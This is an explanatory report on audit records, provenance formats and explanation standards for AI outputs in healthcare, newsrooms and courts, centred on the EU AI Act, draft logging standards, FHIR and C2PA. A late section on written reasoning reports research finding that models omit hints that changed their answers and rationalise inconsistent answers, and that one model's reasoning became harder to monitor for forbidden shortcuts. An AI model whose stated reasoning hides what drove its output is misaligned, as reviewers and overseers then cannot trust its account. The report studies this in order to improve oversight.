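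A hospital could reasonably give managers figures for whole teams and open an individual's record only after an error or a clear warning sign. It should tell staff these rules in advance. If the hospital uses an AI system to monitor and evaluate their performance, that system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

An investigator would like the log to keep every image, recording and prompt, but patients and sources are safer if the organisation keeps less. The first remedy is to avoid storing duplicates. For example, a patient's X-ray is already in the hospital's archive, so the log needs only the X-ray's hash and a reference to the archived file.

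The log in *PerceptFence* goes further and records information about decisions but not the text or speech behind them. This protects privacy well, but the log would not show whether a radiologist had corrected a draft. To show that, the hospital has to keep the draft as well, with tighter access than the log. IHE's specification hides rejected AI findings from routine use but lets authorised staff retrieve them for quality checks. Makers and regulators can often work with totals, or with individual cases after the hospital has removed identifying details.

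A hash can still reveal the information it is meant to hide. Anyone with a list of the hospital's 50,000 patients can hash every name and look for a match. Similarly, a company with the original of a leaked memo can hash it and discover that the newspaper has an identical file. The usual defence is to add a long, secret random number to the text before hashing it. *Mandato* takes a similar approach, replacing sensitive details with hashes so that an organisation can later prove what a detail was without storing large amounts of personal data in the log.

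This also makes deletion easier. Removing an entry would break the hash chain, but if the draft and its secret number are stored elsewhere, the hospital can delete both and leave the hash in place. Later entries still pass the check, and nobody can recover the draft by guessing. The patient's number and the time of the X-ray should also be stored outside the chain, since they could identify her.

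Once the draft is deleted, the hash is no longer useful, because it can only verify a surviving copy. The hospital should therefore avoid deleting drafts too soon, and should keep any draft involved in a dispute until the dispute is settled. Otherwise, a patient who learns months later that someone missed her pneumothorax may be unable to find out whether the error began with the software or the radiologist.

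## Common standards for audit records

An investigator can trace a missed pneumothorax only if the software kept a log she can read. EU law will soon require logs for some AI systems, and standards bodies are still working out what those logs should contain. Hospitals, newsrooms and courts also have their own record formats, designed for other purposes.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives three purposes for the logs: to help identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor its product after sale, and to help the deployer monitor the system in operation. The list does not include helping an injured patient prove what happened, though a log kept for the other purposes may do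 so.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If an X-ray tool runs partly on the vendor's servers, the hospital and the vendor may each hold only some of the logs, so their contract should specify which logs each one keeps.

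The six-month minimum is short for medicine. A tumour missed in January may cause no symptoms until the following year, and a log kept for only six months would be gone by August. Under EU product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. An "appropriate" period for X-ray software is therefore probably much longer than six months, but the Act doesn't give a figure.

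These duties apply only to high-risk systems. They don't cover newsroom transcription and summaries, research tools sold to law firms, and probably police report software and AI scribes that only document a consultation.

Human review doesn't exempt a provider from the duties. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, treat a person's involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. Linked systems also count as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. If a police tool that evaluates the reliability of evidence uses transcripts from a speech model, the logs would presumably have to cover the transcription too.

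### How much a system must log

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1 from CEN and CENELEC, went out for comment in May 2026 and is due for publication in May 2027. It is not specific to any sector. Under its definition of traceability, logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. A hospital that used an X-ray tool intended for adults on children would fail the second check even if the software worked perfectly.

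The provider has to choose a level of traceability based on the harm that could result. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury, so a false match that puts someone in jail counts. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For a missed tumour, this rule is much better than keeping logs for six months, but it is harder to apply because the provider has to estimate how long the tumour could go unnoticed.

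The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. This could be very useful for human review, because if a radiologist is expected to open an image before signing, the software can record that she did not. But the draft's examples of loggable changes all concern the machine, such as sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality.

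The contents list published by DIN groups the events to log under headings for hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer. Other clauses cover retention, protection of the log and privacy. Only one heading refers to reviewers, and it applies to remote biometric identification. Article 12 requires the logs of those systems to identify the people who verified a match, so where the two-person rule applies, the log should name both reviewers.

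For an X-ray tool, no heading mentions the reviewer, her edits or her reasons. These could be logged under the heading on monitoring by deployers, but the provider decides which events to log based on risk. One manufacturer might record every sentence the reviewer changes, while another records only software faults and version numbers. The companion draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, lists retrospective review as a possible measure, but the second manufacturer's customers would have little to review.

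### The international standard underneath

Much of the technical detail is in a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard describes how to log, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, ties that method to the AI Act through an annex that matches its clauses to the law. A company that wants to follow prEN 18229-1 therefore needs both documents, as well as the European standards on risk and quality management that it refers to.

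ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft put to a vote that November, describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the recorded data and a severity level. Its examples of events include a user override, which would cover a radiologist who rejects a finding. People can also add entries by hand, such as a note explaining the override. The provider must document why it chose to log certain events, how accurate the timestamps are and what happens when the log's memory is full.

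The required content mostly concerns faults that software can detect. According to the clause-by-clause summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), logs must include error codes, their severity and what the system did after a failure, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. When a model writes "No pneumothorax" about an X-ray that shows one, the software has run normally, so there is no error code. The mistake enters the log as an error only if the radiologist overrides it. Unless the log also keeps the model's outputs, it would contain no record of the mistakes that reviewers miss.

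The draft also doesn't require a specific log format. It includes a model data structure only as an example, so two products could both comply even if no single program can read both their logs.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith, and an undated catalogue entry still lists it at that stage. On 21 October, the European Parliament's research service reported that only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI had been published and the rest were still in development. The international edition could have been published separately since June, but none of these sources reports it, so a hospital should check whether it is out before writing the standard into a contract.

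### What the first harmonised standard covers

The only finished standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard describes how a company that provides AI systems should run its development, documentation and controls.

The citation gives a company that follows the standard a presumption of conformity, so an authority now has to disprove compliance, as the European Commission explains. It is less clear which requirements the presumption covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links this standard mainly to Article 17, on quality management, but the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. A provider should therefore read the exact terms of the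 citation.

An EN 18286 certificate gives little information about a particular product's log. A manufacturer may have an excellent procedure for deciding what to record and still decide not to record a radiologist's edits. The presumption of conformity also has no practical use until the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

### Health records

Hospitals already have a common format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), that could hold much of an audit record. It comes from the standards organisation HL7 and breaks health data into small standard units called resources. An AuditEvent resource records an action on a record, including who took it, when, from which system and whether it worked. A Provenance resource belongs to one version of a document and records who or what produced it and from which sources. It can also include a digital signature.

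The missed pneumothorax would need several of these:

1. A Provenance resource for the draft names the software and its version as the author and the X-ray as the source.
2. An AuditEvent records that the radiologist opened the draft at 14:02:10.
3. A second Provenance resource names her as the author of the signed report, identifies the draft as the earlier version and carries her signature.
4. A third does the same for the correction the next day.

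This works only if the hospital saves the draft as a separate version. Some tools write directly into the reporting window and save nothing until the radiologist signs. The first Provenance resource would then have no draft to describe, and the signed report would appear to be entirely hers. HL7 has a label for information asserted by AI, but a label on the finished report can't show which sentences she changed.

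FHIR also has fields for the purpose of an activity, which are easy to misread. A typical entry, "treatment", records why the radiologist was entitled to open the file, not why she accepted the finding.

### Content credentials for media

Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have developed a format for attaching a signed statement of origin, called a manifest, to photograph, audio and video files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the specification. The format is known publicly as content credentials.

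Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the maternity ward. Her camera writes a set of assertions, such as the time and that a camera captured the image. One assertion contains a hash of the image. The camera then creates a claim that lists the hashes of all the assertions, and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone with suitable software can recalculate the hashes, check the signature and see whether the signer's certificate comes from a trusted issuer. If somebody changes a pixel without updating the manifest, the check fails.

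When the picture editor crops the photograph, her software adds a new manifest that lists the crop and refers to the original as an ingredient. An AI image generator can use the same method to label its picture as synthetic. An editor can also remove a sensitive assertion from an earlier stage, such as a location that would identify a source. The format keeps a record that something was removed.

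The credentials are easy to lose. Many websites strip attached data when they resize an upload, and a screenshot copies the picture without the manifest. A forger can also delete the manifest. If someone stored a copy, an invisible watermark or a database of image fingerprints can sometimes help recover it. Since most genuine photographs have never had credentials, a missing manifest is not evidence that a photograph is fake.

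An intact manifest also shows only that the holder of a key signed these statements about this file. In 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken if he imported it through the camera's multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates. Even a secure camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene.

A signature also does not show that a person reviewed the content. The certificate usually belongs to a camera maker or a software company. The manifest can record that somebody adjusted the brightness, but it has no standard place to record that an editor phoned the hospital to confirm the caption.

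### Chain of custody

The oldest of these practices is the chain of custody used in courts, a record of everyone who has held an item of evidence, with the time and reason for each handover. For digital evidence, an examiner usually makes an exact copy, calculates its hash and works only on the copy. Since 2017, US federal courts have accepted a certificate from a qualified person that the copy's hash matches the original's, so nobody has to testify just to authenticate the copy.

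Custody protects an item once someone collects it, but does not show what happened to it earlier. In *Puloka*, even if the defence had kept flawless custody records for its AI-sharpened video, the pixels the software added would still have been estimates.

AI makes another principle of digital forensics harder to follow. Under British police guidance from 2012, examiners should record every process they apply, so that an independent third party can repeat the work and get the same result. That is reasonable for copying a hard disk, but an examiner who uses AI to transcribe a recording can't promise the same result, because rerunning the same model can produce different text. She would have to preserve the transcript as an exhibit and let the other side check it against the recording.

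### Machine-readable marks on AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark showing that AI generated or manipulated them. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and older systems have until 2 December to comply. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

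A voluntary code of practice supplies the technical detail. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with invisible watermarks because no single technique was reliable enough. Content credentials could provide the metadata. But signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says comes only from harmonised standards.

Text is the hardest case. If a reporter copies an AI-written paragraph into her newspaper's publishing system, any attached metadata is not copied with it. A watermark in the choice of words may survive copying but become harder to detect as she rewrites the paragraph.

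The mark is also separate from the label that readers see. A publisher whose editor has reviewed an AI-written article may leave out the label, but the provider of the model still had to mark the text. So software might identify the article as AI-generated even though readers see no label. In an audit record, the mark is a useful hint about where a text started, but neither the mark nor its absence shows that an editor checked the text.

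### Where the standards leave gaps

The next table compares the fields of a full audit record with these formats. "Logging drafts" means prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 together.

| Field | Logging drafts | FHIR | C2PA | Chain of custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input file and hash | Input, if relevant to risk | Link to the source | Hash of the file | Hash of the copy |
| Processing applied | If the provider selects it | Name of the activity | List of edits | Examiner's notes |
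| Model and version | Yes | Yes | Name of the software | Tools used |
| Settings, prompt and retrieved documents | Optional | Links to documents | Optional | Examiner's notes |
| Raw output | If relevant to risk | If saved as a version | If kept as an ingredient | Only if kept as an exhibit |
| What the screen showed | Screenshots possible | No | No | No |
| Time open | If the provider selects it | Time of opening | No | No |
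| Edits | Overrides | By comparing versions | Type of edit | Changes to the item |
| Decision | Overrides | Status of the report | No | No |
| Reason for the decision | Optional note | No | No | No |
| Sign-off | User ID, if privacy permits | Digital signature | Usually the software's | Signature at each handover |
| Later correction | No set field | New version | New manifest | Supplementary report |

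The formats document files better than they document the people who review them. All of them can identify the software in some way, and three can link a finished item to an earlier one. None requires a record of what the reviewer had on screen or the reasons for the decision. Those two fields would help distinguish a radiologist who never saw the X-ray from one who studied it and made an honest mistake.

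Part of the reason is that screens differ between hospitals and even between users, and a screenshot of every review would fill the log with patients' data. It would be easier to record which items were open, which version of the screen layout was in use and whether any part of the draft was hidden. An investigator could then rebuild the screen when needed.

Reasons are harder to collect well. Requiring them only for rejections discourages reviewers from rejecting outputs. If a reviewer had to explain all of her 300 decisions a day, at ten seconds each, she would spend 50 minutes on it and would soon be pasting in the same phrase. The software could instead ask for a reason in a random 5% of cases, whether she accepted or rejected the output. That would be 15 explanations a day, taking two and a half minutes. This sample would rarely include a case that ends up in court, but it would show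 a hospital how its reviewers usually decide.

### One common core or separate standards

There are good reasons to keep separate standards. Hospitals have spent years adopting FHIR, and a new general format would need to be useful enough to justify adding it. The fields also differ in what a record should reveal. A hospital log has to identify the patient, while a newsroom log must not identify a confidential source, and a law firm's prompts may be privileged. A standard designed for all three might require too little to be useful. The logging drafts, which are meant for every sector, already show signs of this.

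Files and software often move between healthcare, journalism and law. A body-camera recording may start as police evidence, appear on a news site and end up in a hospital's defence against a negligence claim. The same speech model may transcribe a reporter's interview, a medical consultation and an arrest. If, after an update, the model starts adding sentences that nobody spoke, each field would have to discover the fault alone unless they share a standard that lets the first newspaper to notice describe the version and the fault in terms a hospital can search for in its own log.

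A small common core with additions for each field would probably work best. The core would need the input and its hash, the model version, the raw output, the final version, what the reviewer had open, and who decided what and when. Healthcare providers could add the patient and the type of examination, newsrooms could add a code in place of a source's name, and courts could add who has held the original. Each organisation could keep its full record private and share only the model version and the type of error.

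The core should define what the fields mean without prescribing a file format. Existing formats already have much in common, which makes this easier. FHIR's Provenance resource builds on W3C PROV, a general web standard that describes any history in terms of things, activities and the people or programs responsible. The ingredients, actions and signer in a C2PA manifest roughly correspond to these. Translating between the formats would still lose detail. For example, a news site that compresses a police video creates a file with a different hash, so the two records match only if someone has recorded that one file came from the other.

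Nobody has to adopt such a core outside high-risk systems, and a newsroom with five staff has little reason to do so voluntarily. Buyers could do more than legislators to spread it. A few large hospital groups, broadcasters and police forces could require the same fields in their contracts, and vendors would probably supply them to smaller customers too, since maintaining two versions of a log costs more than one.

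The organisations should test the core fields before they rely on them. A tester could stage 20 reviews with known histories, including one in which the image never loaded and one in which a colleague signed under a borrowed login, and give only the logs to an outside investigator. If the investigator can't tell what happened in most of them, the core needs more fields. If nobody needs a particular field in any of the 20, the organisations should consider leaving it out, because patients and sources have to trust them to protect every extra field.

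## What explanations show and how they could be standardised

An audit record can show that a model wrote "No pneumothorax" and that the radiologist had the X-ray open when she signed, but not why the model wrote those words. Many products therefore add an explanation.

### Six kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Software can compute it by covering a small patch of an X-ray and running the model again. If the model's probability of a pneumothorax falls from 0.9 to 0.3, that patch scores 0.6. The software then repeats this across the image. Other methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For models that write text, software can also display attention, which is how much weight the model gave each patch when generating a word.

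Software can instead show similar past cases. It turns a new X-ray into a list of numbers, finds stored X-rays with the closest numbers, and displays them with their diagnoses. A radiologist can compare the images herself, though the numbers may be close only because the images came from the same scanner.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the answer. For a bail risk score, the explanation might be that the person would have been recommended for release if they had missed one fewer court date. There are usually several such changes, and some, such as being ten years older, are no use to the person.

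Source citations link a statement to a document or recording, but a genuine source may not support the statement. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 answers and judged that only 60.6% of the individual sources supported the answer. A model can also retrieve a good source, answer from what it learned in training, and cite the source anyway.

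Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, although it can read like a colleague thinking aloud.

Finally, documents about the system describe its purpose, training and known weaknesses. A radiologist could learn from them, for example, that the model tends to miss small pneumothoraces, but not why it produced a particular output.

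### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. It is useful if people decide better with it than without it.

In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a chest X-ray model that was much better at finding a pneumothorax in patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat one. The model had apparently learned to look for the tube. Suppose such a model reports a pneumothorax and a heat map highlights the drain. The map accurately shows what the model relied on, but it doesn't help a busy radiologist, who may see colour on the correct side of the chest and take it as confirmation.

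If the model instead writes that the edge of the right lung has come away from the chest wall, its explanation is unfaithful, because the drain determined the output. The explanation could still be useful, since the radiologist can look at the edge of the lung and see the pneumothorax herself.

The model misses an untreated pneumothorax in the next patient, who has no drain. An investigator with the earlier heat map might work out why, but the written explanation would mislead her. People who have to find and repair a fault in the model need a faithful explanation, though reviewers can sometimes manage without one.

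### Testing heat maps

A heat map that reflects what a model has learned should change when the model's learned parameters are replaced with random numbers. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this on a trained image model, randomising its parameters one layer at a time and recomputing the maps. Some methods produced very different maps, but with others, including guided backpropagation, the map hardly changed and looked much like the output of a program that only traces edges. Such a map can outline a lung neatly and still contain almost no information about why the model classified it as diseased.

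Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied similar checks to chest X-rays in 2021. They tested eight mapping methods on how well the maps located disease, whether the maps changed when the model's parameters were randomised, and whether retrained models gave consistent maps. Every method failed at least one check. The best map for pneumothorax scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 for marking the right pixels, compared with 0.40 for a model trained to outline the condition.

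These checks can rule a method out, but passing them doesn't prove that a map is right. In 2025, Jiarui Zhang and colleagues found that models combining images and language often directed attention to the correct part of a picture even when they answered the question wrongly. Enlarging that part improved the answers, so the errors apparently came from too little visual detail rather than attention to the wrong place. A radiologist may trust a wrong answer more if the map highlights the area she would have examined.

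A stronger test is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes too, as Lotfinia and colleagues did by swapping X-rays. It requires running the model many times, so a reviewer can't do it during a shift, but a vendor can do it before selling the product.

### A biased model with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations are useful in a randomised experiment published in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases included AI predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased predictions, the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to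 the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps raised it by about two. That improvement could be chance, since the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore makes it hard to rely on heat maps as protection against a biased model, though it doesn't prove they are useless. The clinicians assessed real patients' cases in an online survey, and they might have looked more carefully if someone's treatment had depended on it.

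Written explanations can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In five studies using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped only when they made checking easier. A simulated AI suggested which exit was correct, and for some participants it also highlighted a path. Following a highlighted path to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a difficult maze.

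People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in hard mazes but not in easy ones, presumably because they could find the exit of an easy maze themselves. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow.

A link from a quotation to ten seconds of audio works much like the highlighted path. An editor can play the clip and hear whether the hospital head said "not before spring". A heat map is less helpful because it only shows the radiologist where to look, and she still has to interpret the X-ray herself. The FDA's condition that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation favours explanations that a doctor can check as the editor checks the clip.

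Like links to the source, none of this does much for omissions.

### Is a model's written reasoning faithful?

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they change something that affects its answer and check whether its stated reasoning mentions the change. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so readers can't treat length as a sign of honesty.

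Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both, with plausible reasoning each time. At least one of the two arguments must then be a rationalisation. The rate of such pairs was 13% for the small model GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

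The two studies report very different figures for the same Claude model, mostly because they use different denominators. Chen and colleagues divided by only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the question pairs. Neither figure shows how often reasoning would be unfaithful in a hospital or newsroom, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

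Models may explain the influence of images less reliably than that of text. Sriram Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) found that models rarely mentioned a visual cue that had swayed their answer, and mentioned a written cue more often. Asadi and colleagues (2026) collected confident descriptions of missing images, which are an extreme case because those images cannot have influenced the answers.

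More encouragingly, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that written reasoning reveals much more about a model's process when the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing down the steps. If that holds for professional work, the reasoning behind a complicated drug dose would be a better guide to that process than the reasoning behind a quick judgement about an X-ray.

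That may change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing, such as taking a forbidden shortcut. It differs from faithfulness, since incomplete reasoning can still reveal a shortcut. A law firm that has tested whether it can rely on one model's reasoning has to repeat the test when the vendor installs a new model.

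### What EU law asks for

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Most of the article lists what the instructions for use must contain, including accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and oversight measures. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so a provider of X-ray software could probably comply without explaining individual reports. The duty takes effect at the same time as the other postponed high-risk duties.

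Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the deployer must have based it on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of uses. The right has exceptions and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. A defendant could use it after a bail decision that relied on a listed court tool. A patient usually couldn't use it for an X-ray report, because most medical AI is high-risk through device law and not through the list. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

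Data protection law already gives a stronger right in some cases. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. She asked how the agency had reached that result. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

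The Court decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency might explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

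The words "actually applied" effectively require the explanation to be faithful. An agency that invented a plausible reason afterwards would not meet this requirement, however clear its letter was.

### Why reviewers and affected people need different explanations

A reviewer looks for errors before anyone relies on the output, while an affected person usually wants to understand a decision already made and judge whether to challenge it.

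| | Reviewer | Affected person |
|---|---|---|
| When she needs it | While checking, often within a minute | After the decision |
| What she asks | Is this output wrong? | Why did this happen, and can I contest it? |
| What helps her | The source passage, the uncertainty and the known limits | The main reasons, the data about her and the part that AI played |
| What she can't be expected to have | Time to read a long account | Technical knowledge or access to the system |

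In the credit case, an employee checking the score would need to see the original entries to notice a debt that belonged to somebody else with the applicant's name. The applicant would need to learn that a debt had counted against her, in words she could quote in a complaint. A single text for both would probably be too long for the employee and too technical for the applicant.

### What the published standards contain

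In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining AI systems. It defines an explanation as an understandable expression of either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. In the chest drain example, the heat map expresses a rationale and the sentence about the edge of the lung expresses a justification, so both are explanations under the specification.

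The distinction is useful, but the specification also allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness. A credit agency that took this advice too far could give an applicant a clear explanation that doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied".

ISO/IEC TS 6254 has a clause on evaluating explanations, but it is guidance and doesn't require vendors to run a test. The contents list of the March 2025 draft includes an annex with headings for over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload, all ways that explanations can do harm.

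ISO/IEC 12792 followed in November 2025, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025). It classifies the information that an organisation might disclose about a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. For an X-ray tool, the entries would include functional limitations and precluded uses, such as reading children's X-rays. A company that builds a scribe on another firm's model can refer to that firm's documentation and add its own.

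Not every item applies to every system, and an organisation may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each one. That flexibility is sensible for a document meant for every industry, but it means two vendors could both use the classification while only one discloses how often its model misses a pneumothorax.

Neither document can settle what Article 13 requires because, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. The brief suggests using the ISO/IEC classification as a foundation and adding concrete requirements for what providers must write and what that text must achieve.

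### The transparency part of EN 18229

Those requirements should appear in the European 18229 series, but the place of transparency in the series has changed. In February 2026, it was still in Part 1 with logging and human oversight, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A March record from Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), put it in Part 3 with human oversight. In the drafts later released for comment, Part 1 covers only logging (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*) and Part 3 covers only human oversight (listed by DIN).

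StandICT.eu now lists transparency as Part 2 of EN 18229, without a date or stage. In May, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) still used that number for accuracy and robustness. A hospital contract that cites only "EN 18229-2" could therefore cover the wrong subject, so it should also give the standard's title and date.

| Document | Status | Contents | Does it require a test of explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
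| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published September 2025 | Terms, aims and methods | No, it gives guidance on evaluation |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Published November 2025 | A classification of information to disclose | No |
| Transparency part of EN 18229 | Draft | Terms, requirements and guidance | Unclear |

The oversight standard may instead introduce a test involving reviewers. JRC expects it to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures prevent or reduce risks, with people taking part where necessary. A provider that offers a heat map as an oversight measure would then need evidence that the map helps prevent or reduce risks.

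### What a common format could require

A common format would not have to prescribe heat maps, citations or any other method. It could require five pieces of information, the first three with each output and the last two once for each version of the system:

1. A link from each statement to the part of the source that supports it, such as a region of an X-ray or a few seconds of audio. The format should mark whether the link is a rationale or a justification in the sense of TS 6254.
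2. The uncertainty, with evidence that the confidence values match actual outcomes.
3. Known limits that matter for this case, such as a poor record with portable X-rays.
4. The result of a faithfulness test, including the method and the kinds of cases.
5. The effect on reviewers, measured on outputs with known errors.

For the faithfulness test, a vendor could cover the region of each X-ray linked to a statement and count how often the statement disappears from the draft. Suppose it disappears in 70 of 100 drafts, but in only 15 when the vendor covers a random region of the same size. The links would then reflect much of what determined the output. The test is imperfect because a grey square is unusual in a chest X-ray and may itself change the output.

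Tests of how explanations affect reviewers should count the correct outputs reviewers spoil as well as the errors they catch. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong before review, and explanations raise the share of errors caught from 60% to 70% but also raise the share of correct outputs spoiled from 1% to 3%. Under the review formula, wrong outputs after review rise from 29.5 to 43.5 per 1,000. A vendor that published only the higher catch rate could therefore advertise an explanation that increased the number of wrong outputs.

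Such a test is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the vendor needs about 350 errors in each group. If a tenth of the test drafts contain an error, each group needs 3,500 drafts, and reading all 7,000 would take about 311 hours at Northwestern's pace. Unlike a single hospital, the vendor can spread this cost over all its customers, but it would have to repeat the test after any update that might change the result.

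### The risk of box-ticking

Vendors could fill in all five fields without helping anyone. A citation could link to a 90-page guideline instead of a paragraph. The known limits could be one sentence saying that AI makes mistakes, repeated under every draft until reviewers stop reading it. A vendor could run the faithfulness test on easy cases. A fixed format might also discourage better explanations devised later.

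Vendors can already do all this without a format, and buyers then have nothing to compare. A format makes poor answers easier to expose if it requires results that outsiders can check. A hospital can open 30 links and see how many lead to the right region, and a university can repeat a published test. The format should let vendors choose their method of explanation, so that a vendor with a better one only has to report its results in the same terms.

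For this to work, a regulator or a group of hospitals would have to check the results by repeating some of the tests. Small vendors might need shared test cases to afford their own testing.

The format should also let a vendor report that it offers no explanation, or that the one it tried did not help. If every product had to display one, vendors would add heat maps to satisfy the rule, and these could distract reviewers from the X-ray. An explanation that is faithful but doesn't help reviewers could stay in the audit record, where an investigator can open it after an error.
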